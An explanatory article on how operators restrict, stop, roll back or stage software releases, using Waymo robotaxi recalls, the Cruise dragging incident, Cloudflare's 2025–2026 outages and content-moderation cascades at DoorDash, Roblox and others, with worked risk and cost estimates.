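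On 20 November, neither side had much evidence about the hotfix, because Waymo had finished installing it on every car only three days earlier. At the earlier pace of 1.5 violations a week, it would have taken two weeks of normal school traffic in Austin without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. The district reported another incident on 1 December, according to a Reuters story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That was two weeks after Waymo finished the installation, and those weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday.

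Stopping the cars would have protected children during the wait, but nobody could have found out whether the hotfix worked. Waymo could have protected children and tested the hotfix by letting the software drive its Austin cars during those eight hours with trained drivers on board to brake if a car set off too soon. At $30 an hour, this would have cost about $24,500 a day for every 100 cars. Favarò and colleagues list partial suspension of the service among Waymo's possible responses to a new risk, and the company later restricted its cars because of floods and freeway roadworks.

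### Violations after the hotfix

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to treat the fault as a recall. This gave legal status to the hotfix that Waymo had finished installing in mid-November but didn't change it, so complaints that cars were still passing buses "after the recall" were about that earlier hotfix.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that there were two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January, Austin's total had reached 24.

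That made five violations in about six weeks of term, compared with the nine expected at the earlier rate. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been about one in nine. The hotfix clearly did not eliminate the violations. It may well have reduced them, but there were too few in Austin to confirm that.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

The best-documented of these later violations happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, and it did not begin with a driving error by the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

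An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by, and the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

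Remote assistance makes the car wait for a human check before it acts. The car can wait safely here because it has already stopped, so a delay of several seconds inconveniences other traffic without endangering the children. But the check can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one, as it did on 12 January. If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

Suppose Waymo's cars send 1,000 such questions, 900 of them about buses with active signals, and workers give the wrong answer to 2%. Then 18 cars would pass a loading bus. If the cars always waited when unsure, none would, but they would also get stuck behind the other 100 buses, perhaps for a long time if a bus had parked. Requiring two workers to agree before a car may move would reduce the 18 to fewer than one if the workers' mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably would not be independent,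 because both workers would be looking at the same pictures.

The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No". A poor view of the bus, a badly worded question and carelessness would each need a different remedy. The November hotfix could not have prevented the mistake, because the software had stopped the car for the bus and was waiting for an answer. In December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote workers and the grounds on which they could allow a car to pass a stopped school bus. A US Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about robotaxi companies' use of remote workers, according to School Bus Fleet.

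### NHTSA's second investigation

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall corrected the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after every car had the hotfix, and the agency wants to know why.

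This is weaker evidence against the hotfix than it may seem. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, but NHTSA could draw on nearly twelve months of driving after the hotfix. Even if the rate of incidents had fallen by three quarters, more incidents could have happened after the hotfix than before it. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so nobody outside the agency and Waymo can calculate the two rates.

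Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, a statement also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If violations had continued at the 2025 pace, Austin alone would have had about 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of term between March and November. If Waymo's statement is accurate, its cars have improved a great deal, at least where buses have cameras. But the violations in December and January show that the hotfix alone was not enough. It probably removed the fault that the August release had introduced, while later changes dealt with other reasons the cars, or the people assisting them, failed to wait for a bus.

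## Restricting or stopping robotaxis while a fix is built

A rollback can't fix a fault that has been in every version of the software. Older versions of Waymo's software probably passed school buses too, which limited what a rollback could have achieved. The operator can still restrict the cars' operation so that they avoid situations they handle badly, or stop them altogether. Waymo did both in 2026, first because of flooded roads and then because of roadworks on freeways.

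### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The recall covered driving systems dating back to March 2022, so Waymo probably had no earlier version that would have stopped.

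Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars the same day. It changed their maps and tightened its weather controls to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and on 6 May engineers were still developing the permanent fix.

A restriction can be this quick because it doesn't change the driving software. Engineers don't need to find the cause of the fault or prove that a new behaviour works, since the cars just do less of what they already did. But the engineers do need a way to predict where the danger will be, which is hard with floods.

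A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. Waymo told AJC (2026) that these advisories were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer a question about how its cars would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. A weather-based restriction would presumably not help with that.

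Waymo then imposed a much blunter restriction, halting its service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Suppose a city has 60 rainy days a year and its roads flood on three of them. Stopping whenever it rains avoids every flood but also loses 57 days of service when the roads don't flood. Waiting for official warnings loses far fewer days, but some cars will be on the road when a warning comes too late.

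### Roadworks on freeways

Robotaxis can avoid freeways more easily than floods because freeways are always in the same place. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and within a year it had restricted those rides three times.

The first restriction followed six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does not give the extent of this restriction or the date it ended.

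On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Some of the cars may not have recognised the roadworks. The software could also give too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and so steer a car into a closed lane. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily have corrected that weighting.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time the repair took weeks. The company began installing new software on 16 June, 28 days after the restriction, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and finished the installation on 29 June. The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in roadworks. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a closed area.

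On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo responded on 6 November with an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

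California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including those outside California. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

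On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

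### When to lift a restriction

Lifting a restriction is itself a release, because it sends cars back into the conditions where they failed. While the restriction lasts, the operator gets no evidence from driverless cars in those conditions, so it has to rely on simulation and supervised driving.

A trial period after the return would help, but it might not have been enough here. The 13 events in spring happened on only three dates. Cars that pass the same cones on the same night will probably make the same mistake, so counting dates is a better measure of independent failures than counting cars. Three dates in 38 days is roughly one every 13 days, or somewhat more often after allowing for the April restriction. By the 3/*r* rule, about 38 days of normal freeway service without an incursion would have given 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

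Waymo might well have passed that test. The closed-lane events in the November recall date from 1 October onwards, 98 days after cars began returning to freeways. If there were no such events during the summer, the June update may have worked for the roadworks that cars met then, and something else may have changed by October, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving or how crews laid out cones.

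It would therefore make sense to decide in advance what would bring the restriction back. There were eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo would have prevented most of the other ten by leaving the freeways after the first. In May it had acted within a day, but in November it tried a narrower measure first and began the general suspension six days after the incursion at Burlingame. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and a rule that closes every freeway after one mistake would interrupt service often. But by November the company had already tried twice to correct this known fault.

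The two spring corrections also dealt with different ways of entering roadworks. Before lifting the ban, California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to hazards in general, including construction zones and emergency vehicles. That is a harder test than showing that the last mistake won't happen again, and probably a better one. Waymo can prepare without waiting for chance encounters, because road agencies schedule many closures and a supervised car can visit several in a night.

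### Stopping the car

A restriction applies before a car starts a journey or makes a turn. If something goes wrong while the car is moving, it needs a fallback, which for a driverless car is usually a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the standard levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A robotaxi has to reach that state by itself, whereas at lower levels of automation a person may have to bring the car to it.

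A car travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs almost 10 seconds and 140 metres to stop. Every half second before the fallback takes over adds another 14.5 metres, so the car can't wait for an old version of its software to load or for a remote worker to respond. It needs a stopping plan that it updates as it drives, and enough working sensors, computing power and brakes to carry out that plan after something else has failed.

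The car also has to choose where to stop. Braking in the lane is simplest, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. Pulling over gets it out of traffic, but it has to drive for longer and know that the space beside it is clear. During the Atlanta storm, a Waymo taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, its passenger told AJC. A remote worker had to reverse it out, and about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road.

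In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car badly hurt a pedestrian by pulling over after a crash. A car with a human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the driverless car, which was run by Cruise, a company General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA that November, the software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to move out of traffic. The correction made the cars stay where they were after a crash like this one.

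The car had to make its first stop within a fraction of a second, but once stationary it could have waited for a person to look at its cameras before moving again. Waiting unnecessarily might have blocked a lane for several minutes or led to a rear-end collision, but moving could have killed someone trapped under the car. After any collision with a possible pedestrian, it is much safer for a car to stay still unless there is good evidence that moving won't hurt anyone.

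A canary release would almost certainly have missed this fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the company's cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles, and they had driven only about 5 million without a driver. Engineers could have found the problem sooner by testing the fallback deliberately, with a dummy under the car or in simulation.

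### Hundreds of cars stopping at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at around the same time that a backlog built up, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

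For one car, waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback that delays a few drivers for perhaps half a minute. Delays can become much longer when many cars need the same workers. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and request help at one in ten. That makes 16 requests a minute. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, eight workers can keep up. With only four, about 180 cars will be waiting after half an hour, even though waiting cars send no new requests, and the last in the queue will wait more than 20 minutes. Without more workers, the queue would grow until about half the fleet was waiting.

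Amazon's engineers ran into the same problem in about 2001, when every web server switched to the same database at once. A power cut makes the problem worse for cars because they take up physical space. A stopped car can block other cars, buses and fire engines, and the resulting traffic slows anyone sent to move it.

The cause can also lie inside the company. On 31 March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police provisionally blamed a system failure. If many cars depend on one central service, losing it can stop them all, however well each car handles its own faults.

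Waymo said after the power cut that it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. The cars would then make most decisions without the remote workers they share, though a car that crosses without confirmation may sometimes be wrong. A remote worker could also confirm once that the signals in a district were out, and the company could send that answer to every car there. It could also keep other cars out of the district, combining a restriction with the fallback. Whichever method a company uses, it needs to test it with hundreds of simulated cars at once, because Waymo's confirmation requests would have worked well in a test with one car.

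### The cost of keeping cars off the road

Restricting robotaxis costs money, but a narrow restriction costs much less than a full stop. Suppose 100 cars each make 20 trips a day at $20, and keeping the cars off freeways loses a tenth of those trips. Over the 37 days between Waymo's May restriction and its return to freeways, the company would lose $148,000 in fares. Stopping all the cars for that long would lose it $1.48 million. Trips that avoid the freeway also usually take passengers longer.

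A more serious objection is that withdrawing safe cars leads to more deaths. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's safety record with California's ban. If the figures are right and people switch to ordinary cars, some of them will be hurt in crashes that Waymo would have avoided.

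Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles, Waymo's cars have 95% fewer, and a freeway closure moves 5 million miles of travel to human drivers. The closure would then cause about one extra serious crash. If it also prevented ten incursions into roadworks, it would be worthwhile only if more than about one in ten of them would have seriously hurt someone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events that autumn, but even if those events were independent, 11 are too few to rule out a risk of almost one in four, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the closure would save lives.

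The objection is weaker against a restriction than against a full stop. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets after the November ban, so many trips that would have used a freeway probably stayed with Waymo, although ordinary streets have hazards too. The 95% figure is also an average, so a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be more dangerous in a construction zone, where the people most at risk are road workers, who don't benefit from the ride.

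The objection is stronger when a company halts service in a whole city or a regulator withdraws a permit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the 2023 collision, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the United States. Cruise had not restarted its driverless taxi service when General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

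## Cloudflare, November 2025: a bot filter updated everywhere every few minutes

A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road while it works on a fix, but a filter that blocks hostile web traffic protects nobody while it is off. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so the company running the filter has a strong reason to send each update everywhere at once. Cloudflare updated one part of its bot filter this way every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a bad update disrupted much of its network for about three hours. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Cloudflare estimates roughly 20% of websites use its services.

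The filter scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a person, and each site's owner decides what to do with the scores. A shop might block every request with a low score. A machine-learning model calculates the score from individual traits of the request, called "features", which it reads from a file. In the main account of the outage, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), writes that the file has to go out quickly and often because attackers change tactics quickly.

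Cloudflare released the model itself much more cautiously. It first ran every new model in shadow mode, according to *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*. It then used the model on a growing share of traffic, with checks at each step, according to *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*. Cloudflare released new versions of its network software to employees first, then to free customers and then to everyone else.

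Cloudflare did not put the feature file through any of these steps because it treated the file as configuration, meaning settings and data that a program reads while it runs. A bad data file can crash a program just as bad code can, but configuration changes reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

### The file that was too long

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions on the database that supplied the feature file. The program that built the file queried for a list of columns in a table but didn't specify which database it meant. Until then, the query had returned each column once. With the new permissions, it also returned the columns from a second, underlying copy of the table, so the file contained duplicates.

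The model used about 60 features, and Cloudflare's proxy, the program that all requests pass through, had room for 200. The limit existed because the proxy set memory aside in advance to save time. The need for fast decisions therefore contributed to the failure along with the need for fast releases. The bad file had more than 200 features. (Prince says that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so the old file probably held more rows than the model used, or the number of rows grew by more than that.)

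Errors began at 11:20, or at 11:28 according to the timeline in the same account, then stopped and started again. Engineers were changing the permissions on one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes a new file went to the whole network, and it was bad only if it came from a part that had already been changed. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from a company that monitors internet services, describes tests that succeeded at 11:35, failed at 11:40 and succeeded again at 11:45. The permission change was released gradually, but because every server depended on the resulting file, this only made the fault intermittent.

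Internal faults don't usually clear up by themselves every few minutes, so the engineers suspected an attack. There had recently been several very large ones, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, happened to go down at the same time.

### Three hours to restore an old file

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people started investigating a minute later. They first noticed errors in Workers KV, a storage service, and tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file had caused the problem. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked, and by 14:30 they had sent it everywhere.

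Counting from 11:28, Cloudflare took 129 minutes to identify the file as the cause, another 47 to prepare and test the old version, and six more to distribute it.

Such frequent releases probably made the diagnosis harder. When a car starts braking for no reason the morning after an update, it is natural to suspect the update. Cloudflare released a feature file every five minutes, so a fault at any time would have closely followed a release. The change at 11:05 was a better clue, but engineers had made it to a database, not to the proxies that were crashing.

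Cloudflare could have restored the old file before it knew the cause. At worst, the filter would have been slightly out of date, whereas Knight's rollback activated dangerous code. When a reversal carries this little risk, it makes sense to try it before diagnosing the problem, though someone still has to suspect the file. The team did limit some of the damage before the diagnosis by moving Workers KV and Access, a login service, off the failing proxy at about 13:05.

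Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, gives other reasons for the slow recovery. Security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal systems depended on others that were down. Even after the file was restored, a backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed the customer dashboard between 14:40 and 15:30, and engineers were restarting services until 17:06.

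### Failing open and failing closed

A filter fails open if it lets through traffic it can't check, and fails closed if it blocks that traffic. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the two failed differently. The new proxy in effect failed closed, returning an error for any request that needed a bot score.

The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, marking them all as automated. Sites that used the scores to block bots therefore blocked people too, but those that didn't use the scores were unaffected. Although this did less damage overall, a false zero is hard to tell from a real one. Sending no score would have been safer, because site owners could then have written a separate rule for missing scores.

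Failing closed harms visitors and the site they want to use, while failing open harms whoever the filter was protecting, such as shoppers whose stolen passwords a bot is trying out. For Access, failing closed was clearly right, since failing open would have let people into companies' internal systems without checking who they were. Cloudflare's email filter lost one source of information and kept running with less accurate spam detection, which was also reasonable.

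Some customers effectively chose to fail open by sending visitors straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of them leave Cloudflare at around 11:48. The social network X left at about 13:40 and stayed reachable, although its network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Turner, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, said several high-profile sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours, and that attackers could have seen this from public address records. Other customers wanted to leave but couldn't, in some cases because the dashboard's login page used a Cloudflare bot test that was also down.

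Whether it is better to fail open or closed depends on the site. Suppose a shop takes $20,000 an hour, so failing closed for three hours loses it $60,000 in sales. If it fails open for the same three hours, bots try 100,000 stolen passwords an hour and one in 1,000 works, which gives attackers 300 accounts. If the harm is $50 per account, the total is $15,000 and the shop should fail open, but at $500 per account it is $150,000 and the shop should fail closed. The shop might also care more about its sales than about its customers' accounts, since the customers bear much of the harm from a break-in. That harm can also be harder to reverse, because a visitor who sees an error page can come back later, but the shop can't undo a data theft.

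Often the best choice is to "fail stale", which means continuing with the last version that worked. In November, each server could have rejected the file it couldn't read and kept the previous one. That would have rolled back the change automatically, without anyone having to diagnose the problem, and the only drawback would have been a filter that was a few minutes or hours out of date.

### The outage of 5 December

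Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage while protecting customers against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To catch more attacks, engineers gradually released a change that let the proxy hold up to 1 megabyte of each request in memory for inspection, instead of 128 kilobytes. They then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off using the system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

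They did this with a kill switch that had worked well in earlier incidents but that nobody had applied to this type of rule. The switch triggered a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. Sites that used both that proxy and a standard set of security rules returned errors. These sites accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The new proxy, which had done worse in November, didn't have the bug.

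The change and its reversal each took about a minute to reach every server. The outage lasted 25 minutes because the reversal didn't begin until 21 minutes after the first alert. Access controls again kept staff from the tools they needed.

Failing stale would not have helped here, because the servers could read the instruction. A canary release probably would have, and there was plenty of time for one, since the change that went everywhere at once only switched off an unused tool and could have waited until the next day. Even the urgent defence against a live threat went out in stages. Cloudflare concedes in its plan that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary".

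### How long a defence can wait

Cloudflare had a better reason to deploy the feature file quickly than it had for the testing tool. But it could still have loaded the file on a single test server before publishing it. This check would have taken seconds and prevented the November outage.

A canary delays each new file. If a file comes out every five minutes and recognises every method of attack in use when Cloudflare built it, a new method that appears at a random moment goes unrecognised for two and a half minutes on average and five at most. Testing each file on 1% of traffic for a minute first would raise those times to three and a half minutes and six for the other 99%. Cloudflare could still release a file every five minutes, because each test would end before the next one began.

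If bots are trying 1,000 stolen passwords a second on one site and one in 1,000 works, they get into 60 more accounts in that extra minute.

In return, at Cloudflare's average of 46 million requests a second, a canary on 1% of traffic tests each file on about 27.6 million requests in a minute. By the 3/*r* rule, that gives a 95% chance of encountering any fault that affects at least one request in nine million. A crash like November's would have been obvious within a second. The database would have kept producing bad files, but if each had failed on 1% of traffic for a full minute before an automatic check rejected it, only 0.2% of traffic would have failed on average.

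Suppose each new method of attack hits one customer in 1,000, and a minute of attack harms a site as much as a minute offline. The extra minute of delay would then do as much harm as a three-hour outage of the whole network after about 180,000 attacks. If the canary prevented one such outage a year, it would be worthwhile unless attackers came up with roughly 500 new methods a day.

A one-minute canary is much worse at finding a file that wrongly blocks some human visitors. Such a file would raise the share of requests that the filter treats as automated, but so should a file that correctly catches a new attack. To tell the two apart, engineers need traffic whose origin they already know, or complaints from people the filter has blocked, which may take hours to arrive. A ten-minute canary would raise the average wait to twelve and a half minutes, five times the wait without one, and would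 still be too short for most complaints to arrive. For an emergency rule, engineers might do better to start with the sites under attack, since those sites gain the most from it and their owners can agree to the risk.

### What Cloudflare had changed by late 2026

Cloudflare promised to stage configuration changes on all its production systems by the end of March 2026. On 20 February, while that work was under way, it caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare. Engineers had written a program to delete blocks customers no longer wanted, replacing a risky manual procedure. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a badly formed query gave the program a list of every block, and it began deleting them all.

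The program worked through the list gradually. When an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. Restoring them took more than four hours, because about 300 had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send those settings back to every machine. The gradual pace limited how many customers the fault affected, but it didn't make the deletions easier to undo. Cloudflare was building a system of saved snapshots to make such changes easier to reverse, but hadn't finished it. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that a company that knows about a risk remains exposed to it until the fix is ready.

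That spring, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the two global outages. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and rolls back automatically. Servers that can't read a new file keep the old one where possible, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on the service. Engineers have backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in an April drill.

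Cloudflare still releases often, even with staging. In one week, its engineers started more than 50 releases of the system that runs customers' programs, each going to free customers first and often starting before the last had finished. That is about one every three hours, still far less often than every five minutes. The announcement says only that configuration changes no longer go everywhere instantly "in most cases", and it doesn't say how long the stages last for the feature file.

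By 25 October 2026, Cloudflare had listed outage reports for six failures of its own network between June 2025 and February 2026, and none for later failures. At the earlier rate, the chance of eight months without a reported failure would be under 1%, so the network has probably become more reliable. But Cloudflare decides which failures to write up, and the count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from staging.

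## Checking posts and chatbot output before they appear

Cloudflare's bot filter has to score a request before the website answers it. A service that publishes people's posts and messages can hold each item until a filter has checked it, but the item then appears later. It can instead publish immediately, check afterwards and take down whatever breaks the rules. This leaves time for slower and better models, but people may see an item that breaks the rules before it comes down.

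### Before or after publication

Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) describes a system that checked tweets both before and after publication. One program checked each tweet before the site accepted it, and could refuse the tweet or make the sender pass a test to prove they were human. Another kept checking accounts and tweets after publication, using models and data that were too slow for the first check. Periodic jobs looked for patterns over longer periods. Spam fell by 55% when Twitter turned on the pre-publication checks, though this was a simple before-and-after comparison.

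Facebook's Sigma system checked every status update, message and "like" before it took effect, handling more than a million requests a second, according to the company's *Fighting spam with Haskell*. A check that used too much memory could slow down others on the same machine, so Sigma cut off any that did.

Twitter's rule changes went live in seconds, which cut its reaction time to new spam from hours or days to minutes, and Facebook's went live in minutes. Each machine used the new rules for new requests and kept the old ones until the requests already using them had finished, so updates didn't interrupt anyone. Updating rules this quickly carries the same danger as Cloudflare's feature file. At a million requests a second, a rule that wrongly blocks one action in 1,000 will block 180,000 legitimate actions in three minutes. Facebook automatically rejected code that mixed up different types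 of data. That check prevents many crashes but can't detect a rule that is too strict.

Discord, a chat service, has released its own rules engine for others to use. Miller and Ayu explain in *Osprey* that a program can send the engine an event and either wait for a verdict or carry on. In December 2025, Discord was running about 400 million actions a day through 2,288 rules, and could add a rule without redeploying the software. When traffic surges, the engine can prioritize events that someone is waiting for. The social network Bluesky uses the same engine for over 45 million events a day, which lead to more than 100,000 automated enforcement actions, according to ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*.

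Whether to check before or after publication depends largely on how soon people will see the item. Suppose a public post gets ten views in its first minute and 5,000 over the following day. If a check removes the post 30 seconds after publication, about five people will have seen it instead of about 5,000. A private message may have only one reader, who opens it within seconds, so a later check prevents very little.

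Chat services therefore tend to check messages before showing them. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform popular with children, reported filtering 6.1 billion chat messages a day within milliseconds. Its voice classifier takes up to 15 seconds, which is too long to delay every sentence in a conversation, so Roblox lets speech through and warns the speaker afterwards.

Instagram also checks photos and videos each time it is about to recommend them. Instagram Engineering's *Five things I learned about working on content quality at Instagram* explains that a classifier that runs at upload can examine only the item and its caption, while one that runs later can also use comments and other reactions. The later check especially suits recommendations, because Instagram can replace a doubtful photo with another without making anyone wait. Instagram kept the upload check too, partly because the later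 model could miss rare kinds of violation.

### A cheap model in front of an expensive one

The food delivery company DoorDash checks every chat message between customers and couriers before delivering it. It uses a cascade, in which a faster model clears most messages and a large language model (LLM) judges the rest. If the LLM judged all of the more than 4 million messages sent each day, it would take an average of 2 to 10 seconds for each one, according to *SafeChat*, a 2026 talk by Pereira, a DoorDash engineer.

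The system first removes empty messages and common pleasantries. A small model that DoorDash trained then scores how likely each remaining message is to be unsafe. If the score is 0.5 or less, DoorDash delivers the message. Otherwise the LLM scores it separately for threats, profanity and sexual content, and DoorDash uses those scores to choose a response. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insult or a threat entirely. It also offers the recipient of a threat a free cancellation.

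In an earlier article about the system, Pereira (2025) reported that the small model handled 99.8% of messages alone and usually responds in under 300 milliseconds, while a message it flags can take up to three seconds. The 2026 talk says only that less than 10% of messages go to the LLM. At 4 million messages a day, the 2025 figure implies 8,000 daily LLM calls, and the 2026 figure implies fewer than 400,000.

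A hypothetical service that handles 10 million messages a day illustrates the savings. Its cheap model takes 50 milliseconds and costs $1 per million messages. That model passes 5% of messages to the LLM, which takes two seconds and costs $1 per thousand messages.

average delay = 50 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 150 milliseconds

daily cost = $10 + 500,000 × $0.001 = $510

Sending everything to the LLM would cost $10,000 a day and delay every message by two seconds. The average delay of 150 milliseconds is slightly misleading, because most people wait 50 milliseconds and one in 20 waits just over two seconds.

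The cascade also lets more abuse through. Suppose 50,000 of the messages are abusive, the cheap model wrongly clears 10% of those, and the LLM misses 5% of the ones it sees. Then 7,250 abusive messages get through, compared with 2,500 if the LLM judged everything. The service saves about $2 for each extra abusive message it delivers, and the recipients might not think the saving justifies the harm.

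Once the small model has cleared a message, no later stage can catch it. DoorDash found that its small model was passing abuse written in abbreviations. The LLM might well have understood these messages, but it never received them, so DoorDash had to retrain the small model. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured the same problem in a system for spotting pop-ups and banners that cover web pages. When the first stage halved the number of pages it passed on, it missed about a third of the real overlays. To miss almost none, it had to pass on nearly every page, so the filtering saved nothing.

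Operators can reduce these losses by escalating more of the doubtful cases, but this costs more and doesn't always help much. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening the band of doubtful cases made almost no difference to accuracy on four of five kinds of content. On the fifth, it sent most items to the slowest stage. Roblox reports better results in *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). It now sends messages that its small models can't classify confidently to very large ones, and the company says this cut missed cases of people sharing or asking for personal information by a factor of 20.

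A filter that must check messages before they appear also needs a fallback. When DoorDash's own servers fail, it switches to another company's moderation model, which is slower. It wouldn't use the LLM as the fallback for chat, because the LLM couldn't handle the volume.

### Comparing two filters on the same messages

Shadow mode works much better for filters than for cars, where a recording is of limited use after the first decision that differs. A message is the same whether or not a filter blocks it, so engineers can run two versions on the same messages and compare every decision.

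They can also save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose the old version flags 3,000 of a million messages and the new one flags 3,400, with 2,600 in common. The new version alone flags 800 messages and the old version alone flags 400. Reviewers need to read only those 1,200, because the rest can't affect which version is better. If 500 of the 800 and 100 of the 400 are harmful, the new version catches 400 more harmful messages and blocks as many harmless ones as the old version.

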